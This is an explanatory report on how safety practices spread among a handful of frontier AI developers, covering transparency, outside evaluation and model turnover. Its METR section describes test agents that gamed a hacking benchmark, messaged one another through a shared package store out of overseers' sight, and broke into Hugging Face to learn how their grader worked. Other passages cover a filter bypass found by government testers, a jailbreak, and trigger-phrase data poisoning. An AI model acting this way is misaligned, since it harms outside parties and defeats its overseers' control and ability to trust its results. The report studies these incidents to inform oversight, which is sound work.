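Which figure matters depends on the harm. A chatbot that encourages a vulnerable person's delusions harms its own users, so each company that fixes the problem protects its own customers, and the right measure is average coverage weighted by the number of users. But someone who wants help with a biological weapon can choose the model with the weakest safeguards, and a model that escapes its developer's control could harm people who have never used it. In these cases safety depends largely on the least careful developer. The other developers still matter, because the least careful developer's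 model may be too weak to help an attacker, and five careful companies and one careless one will probably have fewer accidents than six careless ones. For a few purposes a single adopter is enough. If one company finds and reports a flaw in software that everybody uses, everybody benefits, and the probability that at least one of the six does so is above 99.9%.

The 26% figure assumes that the companies decide independently, which is doubtful because they face the same laws, customers and news. If half the time a serious incident or a new law makes every company adopt, and otherwise each adopts independently with probability 0.6, average coverage is still 80%, but the probability of full adoption doubles to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6⁶, or about 52%. Something like this happened after Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September 2026.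 The six companies then agreed on a common date, 31 December 2026, for hiring an external auditor to monitor model safety, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

Companies can also make their conduct depend on their rivals'. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), an expert panel's grading of nine AI companies, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if a model comes close to a danger line. Some now make their promises conditional on what competitors do. In the example, suppose that each company is still willing with probability 0.8 but acts only if all the others are willing too. A single refusal then stops the other five, and average coverage falls from 80% to 26%.

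### What small numbers make easier and harder

The main advantage of having few adopters is that one organisation can talk to all of them. METR is a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot, run in early 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, to assess the risk from AI agents that developers use inside their own companies. One small organisation therefore reached a large share of the leading developers at once, which no medical institute could do with the world's hospitals.

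Methods also spread when researchers change employers. Dario Amodei co-wrote the 2017 paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback while at OpenAI. In 2021 he and several colleagues left to found Anthropic, which later trained its own assistants with the method. When an industry has six leading companies, a few such moves can spread a technique to most of them.

When only a few companies can adopt a method, it is hard to find out whether it works in practice. Suppose three of six companies use it, and those three have the fewest incidents. There are 20 ways to choose three companies from six, so if the method had no effect, chance alone would produce this result one time in 20. An even split like this gives the strongest result possible from a single ranking of six companies. The three adopters are probably also more careful in other ways, and six companies are too few to separate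 the effect of the method from the effect of their general caution.

The small number of developers is also a problem for suppliers. A company that sells a tool to frontier developers has perhaps six possible customers, so one refusal removes about a sixth of its market, whereas a company that sells to hospitals can replace a lost customer. Each developer also has engineers who could build the tool themselves. Investors will probably prefer products with more buyers, so developers or charities must pay for much of the work that commercial suppliers do in older fields.

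### How safety frameworks spread

Published safety frameworks are the best-documented case of a safety practice spreading among AI developers. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and a company first tried it that September. Sixteen companies then promised to publish a framework by signing the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and four more joined later. By December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve had published one: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia.

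METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the other eight companies. It records no framework for 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute or Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

A shared deadline explains the jump in published safety policies better than imitation does, although the count over time looks much like a Bass curve. METR's first comparison, in August 2024, covered three policies. By March 2025, eleven of the twelve companies had published. An earlier copy of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* from that month still listed Nvidia among those yet to publish, and only Nvidia followed by December. The Seoul signatories had promised to publish before the next summit, in France in February 2025, and several did so within days of it. The Bass equation has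 no term for deadlines, so fitting it to these numbers would show strong imitation followed by saturation.

Little more had changed by mid-2026. Of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index, which uses evidence up to 3 June 2026, five had published a framework. Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had not, two years after signing the Seoul commitments. DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed them, although DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies made similar promises in China in December 2024, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported. Of the five published frameworks, the index describes those of Anthropic and Meta as largely in operation, and those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still in progress.

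This practice is fairly easy to adopt, because each company writes its own framework and can leave a lot out, as the low scores in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* suggest. The twelve frameworks also differ. METR found that eight include conditions for halting development and seven include a promise to bring out a model's full abilities during testing. Public promises, a deadline and direct contact with a small group still did not get a framework from every signatory. California has since made publication a legal duty for the largest developers, so later additions will be weaker evidence of voluntary adoption.

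### Control-flow integrity in Windows

Computer security is a better comparison than medicine here, because a few operating-system vendors decide which protections most people's computers have. If having only a few adopters were enough to make adoption quick, good defences would reach users soon after publication.

Control-flow integrity protects programs against attackers who corrupt their memory. A running program often looks up an address to find which code to run next. If an attacker can overwrite that address, the program jumps to code of the attacker's choice. To prevent this, a developer's tools work out in advance which jumps the program could legitimately make, and insert a check before each jump whose destination is known only at run time. If the destination is not permitted, the program stops.

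Martín Abadi, Mihai Budiu, Úlfar Erlingsson and Jay Ligatti published control-flow integrity in November 2005. Microsoft released a version of it, Control Flow Guard, in an update to Windows 8.1 in November 2014, and included it in Windows 10 the following year. Adoption took nine years, even though Microsoft alone decides what goes into Windows and two of the four inventors worked in its research laboratory. This also counts against explaining the quick AI cases simply by the inventors' closeness to the developer.

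Microsoft has not fully explained the delay in public, but some of the obstacles are clear. In the original tests the checks made programs run 16% slower on average, which is a lot to impose on every user. Control Flow Guard slows programs less because it checks only that certain calls go to the start of some valid function, and does not check the jumps a program makes when a function finishes. Old software also had to keep working, and Microsoft reportedly took an early version out of Windows 8.1 before release because of compatibility problems. A program gets the protection only if its maker rebuilds it with the option turned on, so thousands of software companies had to act after Microsoft did.

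Inoculation prompting, by comparison, required very few resources from Anthropic and no cooperation from anyone else, and its adoption took about four months. Two cases can't establish a rule, but they suggest that resource requirements and compatibility affect the speed of adoption more than the number of adopters does. AI researchers should therefore expect adoption to take years when a method slows down a model or breaks products that customers have built on it, even if every leading developer has read the paper.

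### Companies that deploy AI are adopters too

One objection to counting only six adopters is that other companies need to rebuild their software. A bank that uses a model to assess loans, or a hospital that uses one to write up consultations, also decides which safety methods to use. So does anyone who downloads an open-weight model.

*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), a report on a meeting of more than 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists, argues that safety is at least as much a property of the whole system as of the model inside it, and that the people who build such systems are often the last link between safety research and real use. One of its examples is speech-to-text software that doctors use to transcribe consultations. Researchers found that it had put racial commentary, violent language and imaginary treatments into medical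 records. A hospital can check a record against what the doctor remembers, but the model's developer usually has access to neither.

These adopters are numerous. According to François and colleagues, the number of generative AI model repositories on Hugging Face, a site where people share models, rose from 160,000 in January 2023 to 1.57 million in November 2024. Many are surely copies or experiments, so they are a poor count of adopters, but the scale is closer to medicine's than to six. The obstacles also resemble medicine's. Safety tools for open models duplicate one another and often do not work together, which makes them expensive to use, and new risks appear faster than builders can update their safeguards. Companies that use a closed model through its developer's service usually get some filters with it, but those that run an open model must often find and install their own.

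The objection holds for methods applied to a finished model, such as filters, monitoring and limits on what an AI agent may do. These have many potential users, which medicine's remedies require. A good guideline on restricting an agent's access to files would save thousands of companies from working it out separately, and suppliers of filters have a market. But a bank cannot decide what pre-training data, reinforcement learning or pre-release tests OpenAI uses for a model. Those decisions remain with the developer, so methods at those stages have only a few potential adopters. Users of an open-weight model can retrain it, but they can remove safeguards as easily as add them.

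### Sharing among rivals

Six companies could tell one another directly what works and what has gone wrong, so they do not need a guideline written for a whole profession. They already have a body for this, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and that Amazon and Meta later joined. In March 2025, the Forum announced that every member had signed an agreement to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and new capabilities specific to frontier AI (*FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*). The Forum had worked with the companies' experts and lawyers for about a year to settle what the agreement should cover.

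According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026, members have since used the agreement to exchange security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and improved safety protocols. The Forum also drew on it to write documents on emerging practice and to build test datasets for biology and cybersecurity requests that could serve good or bad ends. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the Forum's executive director told a US congressional subcommittee that the Forum had also allocated more than $10 million to security research and evaluations, a small sum compared with the cost of a single leading system.

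Outsiders cannot tell how much safer any of this has made the models. The Future of Life Institute points out that the update does not name the companies that shared information or the kinds of incident involved. A contributor to the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* says the full agreement is not public, so outsiders don't know whether or how the Forum would enforce it. The same contributor sees an advantage in privacy, however, because a company's lawyers may let researchers show a result to rivals but not publish it.

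Rivalry limits what the members have reason to share. They all gain from knowing about a new jailbreak, since the same trick may work on each of their models. They also all lose money when somebody trains a cheap imitation on their models' answers. In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were exchanging information through the Forum to detect such copying, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. But a company that finds a way to train models that are both safer and more useful loses an advantage by sharing it. The agreement covers threats, flaws and dangerous capabilities, but does not list training methods. It is therefore closer to the exchange of attack data among security companies than to a channel for new safety methods.

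Competition law also limits how these companies can cooperate. US law forbids competitors to agree to restrict output, and *AI Pacing Agreements*, by lawyers at Holland & Knight, warns that an agreement among developers to slow down could break this rule. A US law that protects some joint research offers only partial protection. Exchanging technical information is legally much safer. In 2014 the US competition authorities stated that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to break the law, and Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* recommends that statement as a model for AI. The 2014 statement covers signs of attack and defensive measures, but does not settle whether rivals may coordinate how fast they develop models or when they release them.

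The companies disagree about whether they need more protection from competition law. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that the US government consider an exemption for safety work, while OpenAI's head of policy, Chris Lehane, thought none was necessary, as InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026) reported. Meserole asked for clear guidance on what companies may share under competition and export law. Officials have shown little enthusiasm for an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that combining one with regulation "sure sounds like moat-digging", though the head of the Justice Department's competition division offered to meet any developer with a specific concern, according to Mondaq. The companies also face legal risk from customers, who by 19 September 2026 had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google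 and SpaceXAI, alleging that they had illegally agreed to slow down and so reduced the value of subscriptions, as Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reported.

Membership matters more than either limit for harms that depend on the least careful developer. The three companies that failed the Future of Life Institute's 2026 assessment, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, are not members of the Forum. Sharing among the six members can raise average coverage, but it does nothing for a company that never receives the information. The Forum intends to try voluntary sharing with other frontier developers, which would help if the least careful ones took part.

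Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a stronger body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hope to launch by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. 李 reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that it would set rules for reporting incidents, accredit auditors and work out how developers should carry out their voluntary promises. Meta and many open-source developers would probably fall outside its first round of assessments. Including them would address the weakest-developer problem more directly, but it would also strengthen a complaint by Aidan Gomez, head of the smaller developer Cohere, that the leading companies could use safety to set the rules for everyone else and protect their own lead.

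## Can outside researchers improve training practices they cannot see?

Members of the Frontier Model Forum can exchange some information privately, but university researchers and small non-profits have to work from what developers publish. These outsiders cannot watch a developer train its models the way a medical institute can watch a clinic at work.

Suppose a university group invents a way to stop models from cheating on coding tasks. To make it usable, the group has to know the developer's training data, the order of the training stages and what each stage rewards, because a method that suits one training recipe may do nothing for another. It should also know which safeguards the developer already has, since a new one is worth adding only if it catches something the others miss. The group also needs to know how much extra computing and delay the developer will accept and, if the method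 flags or blocks requests, how many mistakes the developer will tolerate on real traffic.

### What developers disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academic researchers have compiled since 2023, is the fullest measure of what developers publish. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, giving one point for each kind of information a company disclosed. The average score was 41. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36.

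Stanford CRFM's own summary, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), reports that OpenAI, Google, Amazon and xAI scored zero on the indicators of basic model information, which include the time and computing a model needs for a standard task. The table compares the index's results with the four things an outsider needs to know.

| What an outsider needs | What developers publish | What they mostly withhold |
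|---|---|---|
| Training recipe | Nine of the 13 companies name their computing provider | Data and computing used; OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI score at most 3 of 34 points for the inputs to training |
| Existing safeguards | Many companies publish results of risk tests | Enough detail about the tests for others to repeat them |
| Compute and latency budget | Occasional figures in research papers | Running time and computing for a standard task, at four of the largest developers |
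| Tolerated error rate | Little | How people use the models, and how often safeguards stop legitimate requests |

None of the 100 indicators directly covers the tolerated error rate. A company can earn points for measuring the effect of its safeguards and for publishing statistics on how often it enforces its usage rules without disclosing how many harmless requests it blocks.

Companies sometimes reveal more in individual documents. Google DeepMind's paper on Gemini probes gives relative costs and explains how its researchers weighed false alarms, and Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 confirms the use of inoculation prompting. But both companies released these details only after they had a working method, too late to help an outsider design one.

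The index's average was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025, but these figures are not comparable. In 2024 the index team began asking companies to submit reports, and much of the rise came from companies using these reports to disclose things they had never published. In 2025 the team replaced 55 of the 100 indicators, left only nine unchanged and made some of the others stricter.

Differences between companies are more informative, since all of them faced the new indicators. Amazon, Anthropic and Google lost between 2 and 6 points, while OpenAI lost 14 and Mistral 37. Meta fell from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report when the team contacted them also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Anthropic and Mistral were among those that stopped, so the team gathered their information itself and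 may have missed some. The evidence that transparency is low is therefore much better than the evidence that it fell steeply.

### When is a false-alarm rate affordable?

Suppose a developer receives 100 million requests a day and an outside group offers it a classifier that detects people seeking help with biological weapons. In the group's tests, the classifier catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless ones. At the developer's volume, that error rate would still produce about 100,000 false alarms a day.

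The developer will want to know how many of the flags are correct. If π is the share of requests that are harmful, *t* the fraction of harmful requests the classifier catches and *f* the fraction of harmless requests it flags, then the share of correct flags is

π*t* / (π*t* + (1 − π)*f*)

If one request in 1,000 is harmful, 47% of the classifier's flags are correct, but if one in 100,000 is harmful, fewer than 1% are. The classifier and its test results are the same in both cases, so only someone who can see the traffic knows which case applies.

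The burden of false alarms also depends on what happens after a request is flagged. If employees spend two minutes on each, 100,000 false alarms a day take about 3,300 hours to review, which is full-time work for more than 400 people. If a language model does the second check, as with the Gemini probes, 100,000 extra checks add little to the cost of answering 100 million requests. If the system refuses every flagged request, the burden falls on users, and on some more than others. Suppose virologists send one request in 1,000 but receive a fifth of the false alarms, because their ordinary questions look most like an attacker's. The system then refuses 20% of their requests, and many will probably switch to a competitor.

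More testing would not solve the outsider's problem. To be 95% confident that a classifier flags fewer than one harmless request in 100,000, a tester has to run it on about 300,000 harmless requests without any flags. Those requests must also resemble the developer's real traffic. But public records of chatbot conversations are old or heavily aggregated, as Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) point out in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*.

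A developer could test an outsider's classifier without sharing its traffic. It could run the classifier on a day's requests, have its own staff check 400 randomly chosen flags, and report the total number of flags and the share that were wrong. A sample of 400 would estimate that share to within about five percentage points. The test would take some staff time, and the outsider would have to trust the developer's count, but it would show whether the method deserved more work.

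Strauss and colleagues propose a larger scheme in which approved academics would receive limited samples of privacy-protected logs, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand the rest. They compare it to the US rules that require banks to report suspicious transactions and protect them from being sued over reports made in good faith. The scheme would help answer more questions than a simple count would, but companies would have to accept much more legal and privacy risk.

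### Which safety topics companies publish on

Strauss and colleagues also examined whether the companies' published research fills the gap. They collected 9,439 generative AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six US universities. With a language model's help, they classified 1,178 of them as safety or reliability research and sorted these by topic.

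The companies' safety papers were increasingly about alignment (training a model to behave as intended) and about testing models, mostly before release. Few dealt with what happens once people use the models. Strauss and colleagues divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions and found that 4% of all the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' covered high-stakes uses and risks such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Only four papers in the collection dealt with moderation and filtering, although filters are among the easiest safeguards for an outsider to supply.

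Safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities', so these numbers do not show that companies neglect safety research. However, the companies publish least on deployed systems, where outsiders depend on them most. Academics can study alignment on a downloaded model, but only the companies have data from running a chatbot for millions of people.

The 4% figure is rough. Strauss and colleagues found the high-stakes papers by searching titles and abstracts for keywords. For medicine these were "hospital", "clinician" and "health insurance", so the search could easily miss a paper on diagnosing skin cancer. They did not collect papers from Meta's own website, and they left out system cards, in which developers describe many of their safeguards. Their data end in March 2025, before the papers on inoculation prompting and Gemini probes were published. The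 probe paper is the kind of work on filtering that they found missing. Companies may also be publishing less overall. The number of papers fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, which may be holding work back for competitive reasons.

### Drug companies and software makers have secrets too

Secrecy alone does not set AI apart from the older fields. In 2008 the psychiatrist Erick Turner and his colleagues checked 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US drug regulator against medical journals. Companies had left nearly a third of the trials unpublished. Of the published trials, 94% seemed positive, but the regulator had judged only 51% of all 74 to be positive.

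Turner's group could discover this because the companies had to register the trials with the regulator beforehand. If a registered trial's results never appear, anyone with access to the register can see that they are missing. Independent investigators can also run their own trial of an approved drug, using the same pills that patients take.

Software makers keep their source code secret, but customers receive the program itself. A security researcher can take apart its machine code, run the program as often as necessary and watch what it does in memory. In August 2015, nine months after Microsoft released Control Flow Guard, Zhang Yunhai of the Chinese security company NSFOCUS gave a talk at the Black Hat conference on ways to bypass it, which he had found without needing Microsoft's source code.

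Researchers using a developer's interface can send prompts to a frontier model and read the answers, which is enough to find jailbreaks, measure how often the model makes things up, or compare different companies' models. They cannot train a probe, because the interface does not give access to the model's activations. When the system refuses a request, they often cannot tell whether the model or a separate filter refused it. They also cannot retrain the model to test a new method, or keep a copy in case the developer changes or withdraws it before anyone repeats the experiment.

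The older fields differ from frontier AI because outsiders can examine the finished product closely, not because the companies are more open. In medicine, registration also lets outsiders find out which tests a company has run. AI developers could adopt this fairly easily. A developer could file a sealed description of each planned safety evaluation with an outside body before running it, and later publish the result or explain why it hasn't. This would expose selective reporting without revealing how the company trains its models, but it would not help researchers who need to know the training recipe.

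### Why developers keep their training secret

Developers have good reasons for some of this secrecy. A drug company can publish its molecule because a patent protects it and anyone can see when a competitor sells a copy. If an AI company published a better training method, its rivals could use it inside their own data centres without anyone knowing.

Publishing the training recipe could also help attackers. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes research in which 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to make a model misbehave when its input contained a particular phrase, regardless of the model's size. A full list of a developer's data sources would show an attacker where to plant such documents, and a detailed account of a filter could help people get past it. Sharing real traffic could also expose private conversations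 that users did not expect a stranger to read.

Other reasons for secrecy protect the company more than the public. Logs can reveal bias, privacy leaks or manipulation, and Strauss and colleagues regard keeping them secret as a rational response to lawsuits and competition. Lists of training data also carry legal risk, and Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a single copyright case. In *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a former OpenAI employee told Transformer that the company's policy, communications and legal staff combed through researchers' papers and commented mostly on how the work would look. The employee added that researchers avoided projects they did not expect to be able to publish. This one anonymous account cannot show how common the problem is.

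The legitimate reasons for secrecy justify keeping the training recipe and the inner workings of filters from the general public. They are weaker reasons for withholding this information from a few vetted researchers under a confidentiality agreement, and they hardly apply to the budget or the tolerated error rate. A developer could announce that it will consider any filter that delays answers by less than a tenth of a second and flags fewer than one harmless request in 10,000. Buyers in engineering often publish such specifications without revealing their designs, and an attacker would learn little from one.

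IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business. But IBM sells mainly to other businesses and is not competing to build the most capable model. The four companies in the index that sell mainly to businesses averaged about five times as many points for disclosing training inputs as the rest, perhaps because business customers ask more questions before they buy. Wan and colleagues do not expect market forces to make the largest developers more open on many of these subjects. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum in the index all scored in the middle, and Wan and colleagues suspect that such companies want to avoid a bad ranking but gain little from a very good one.

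### Working without full access

Researchers who cannot study a closed model can use an open-weight one. They can read its activations, retrain it, remove its safeguards and keep a copy for others to check. According to Bengio and colleagues, the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones in November 2025, and developers of closed models frequently adopt techniques that began on open ones. The first inoculation-prompting experiments used small open-weight models.

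But downloading a model doesn't reveal how it was trained. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all release their weights, yet they averaged only 30 on the transparency index. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, but neither is a frontier developer. A downloaded model also doesn't include data on how the public uses it. Researchers can therefore use open-weight models to show that a method can work, but these models are poor evidence of whether it would be practical for a particular company.

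A researcher can learn much more by joining a company as an employee or a fellow, as four of the people behind the inoculation paper had done at Anthropic. However, Transformer reports that some employees have little more access to models than academics do. Places are also scarce, since applications to the ML Alignment and Theory Scholars programme grew about twentyfold in three years. A company that hires an outsider gains that person's ideas, but other outsiders still cannot see how it trains its models, and the new employee needs the company's permission to publish.

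Government testers can get deep access without joining the company. In September 2025, Anthropic described in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* how it had let testers from the US and British governments' AI institutes examine its filters. It gave them versions of its models with and without safeguards, internal documents, and the scores its classifiers assigned to each request. The testers found they could get a request past an early filter by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed it. They also built a jailbreak serious enough that Anthropic redesigned the safeguards instead of just blocking that attack.

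This is the clearest case here of outsiders improving a safeguard that the public cannot inspect. Anthropic is the only source for how much the testing changed, but it had no obvious reason to invent weaknesses in its own product. The arrangement was voluntary, and it concerned safeguards around a model, which are easier to show outsiders than the training itself. An institute with this kind of access could also test methods from universities on a developer's real systems, making it more like medicine's intermediary institutes.

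### What METR saw inside OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. OpenAI then let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, both non-profits, work at its offices for six days. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), contains much that nobody could have learned from outside the company.

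OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to use a specified weakness in a program to obtain a secret string. This is impossible for an estimated 30% to 40% of the programs. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents separate, but about 1,200 of them eventually used the store as a message board.

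Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without using the specified weakness. They did not just submit the flags, because they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its flag in the wrong way. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI had never set up a transcript check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

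Hugging Face could see from its own systems that somebody had broken in. To find out why, METR needed the agents' transcripts, which include the reasoning they wrote as they worked. Anyone who runs such tests can apply the findings by removing impossible tasks and preventing agents from communicating through shared tools.

METR could also check whether it had enough of the evidence, which someone who receives only a company's selected examples can't do. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR noted the gaps this left, OpenAI invited the team back and provided more, for a total of about 1,300. METR then picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. It concluded that its transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the activity on the message board.

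OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions for the investigation, none of which covered how the behaviour arose in training, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards or whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI had said publicly, however, that agents were already using unauthorised message boards during training in May. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an internal research model that METR could not question. OpenAI said it had also closed the model to its own researchers. It removed some details of how it had trained and used the model, citing intellectual property.

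One researcher mentioned that the agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. This might explain why so many of them took orders from strangers on a message board, and it may be the report's most valuable lead for improving training, but METR could not follow it up. Weeks earlier, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had called on companies to investigate how an agent's motives arose from its training when serious incidents occur.

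Six days was also too short for three people to read more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They therefore relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*. METR states that, except where the text notes it, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. It also admits that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. In an online discussion of the report, one commenter argued that nobody should call the work independent, because METR's future access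 depends on OpenAI's goodwill. Another pointed out that OpenAI had twice let the team return for more data. Both are right. OpenAI was more generous than it had to be, but a company's generosity is a poor basis for an investigation that might embarrass it.

### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with continuing access inside a developer. METR's team was only visiting, and arrived more than two weeks after the attack. An embedded evaluator already working there might have noticed the earlier message boards in May, or at least been able to ask about the training without negotiating a new list of questions.

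In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators from outside organisations. Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to match the commitment, the news agency ANI reported that month. Both companies have also agreed to hire external auditors under the White House accord, but those auditors may not have the same access to training as embedded evaluators. The pledges are less than a month old, so it is too early to judge them by their results.

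The value of outside evaluations will depend on terms that METR lacked in August. Evaluators should be able to choose their questions, including questions about training, and run experiments on the model. The company should be able to remove details that would help attackers or competitors, but an outside party should settle disputes about which details qualify. One commenter on METR's report wanted access like that of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes without letting the airline decide what investigators may examine.

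Even an evaluator with all these powers would mainly find a developer's mistakes, and might not help outside researchers whose methods could fix them. Developers could have the evaluator help these researchers too, with little extra work. The evaluator could run promising outside methods on the company's own models and traffic, and tell the researchers whether the methods worked, how much they slowed the system down and how many harmless requests they flagged. The researchers would then know what to change in their methods without seeing the training recipe.

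## Does safety evidence expire before it can be used?

A developer may replace a model before anyone can use research showing that a safety method works on it. Drug researchers rarely have this problem. The aspirin in a pharmacy today is the same molecule that doctors tested against heart attacks in the 1980s, so the old trials still apply. A company that alters a drug's molecule has a new drug and must start its trials again.

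An AI model can change while its name stays the same. Iacono (2026) points out in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* that product names such as ChatGPT often do not show which version is answering. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 could also pass requests that triggered its safeguards to another model, Opus 4.8. Someone who tested Fable 5 with dangerous questions might therefore have measured Opus 4.8 instead.

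### How often models change

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, ranks models on an index that combines results from more than 50 benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days from its release in March 2023, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it. Seventeen models led between then and June 2026, counting Claude 3 Opus. Their median lead was about seven weeks, and the longest was 98 days, held by OpenAI's o1. Epoch counts any rise in the top score as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error, so the leads would be somewhat longer if it counted only clear improvements.

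A safety test of an OpenAI model loses value when OpenAI replaces the model, not just because Google overtakes OpenAI. How long the test stays useful therefore depends more on how often OpenAI replaces its own models than on how often the lead changes.

Individual developers also release models quickly. According to Epoch's release dates, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and five more Opus models by the end of May 2026, or one about every eleven weeks. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026, with three other main versions in between, about nine weeks apart on average. Google released Gemini 3 Pro five months after Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 3.1 Pro three months after that.

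Some of these releases may be modest updates. If only a new whole number counts, 29 months passed between OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5, though the company released several quite different models in between. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) puts the time between model families at six to nine months, which is a reasonable middle value.

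### A trial of AI help in a biology laboratory

The clearest case of new models overtaking safety evidence is a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). It tested whether AI helps untrained people with the kind of laboratory work that goes into making a virus from its genetic sequence. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had beaten 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to a co-author of the trial writing for METR (2026), but answering questions does not require the steady hands or sterile technique that laboratory work does.

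The non-profit Active Site recruited 153 people from the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. They worked in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions from 26 June to 22 August 2025. Their five tasks were to measure small amounts of liquid, grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA, produce a virus of a kind that carries genes into cells, and measure RNA. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included wrong ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

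The AI models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial measured how much the models could help, not how much help a member of the public could get from them despite their safeguards.

Hong and colleagues registered in advance that their main measure would be how many people completed all three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference this small could easily arise by chance (*P* = 0.76).

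So few people succeeded that the result provides little evidence about moderate effects. Hong and colleagues planned the trial's size assuming success rates of 40% with AI and 19% without. At the success rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

After the trial, they therefore decided to pool the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. It estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 (a reduction of about a quarter) to 2.62. On the model's assumptions, the probability of at least some benefit was 85.5%. Other results also suggest modest help. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, and 69% of them managed to grow cells, compared with 55% of those without it.

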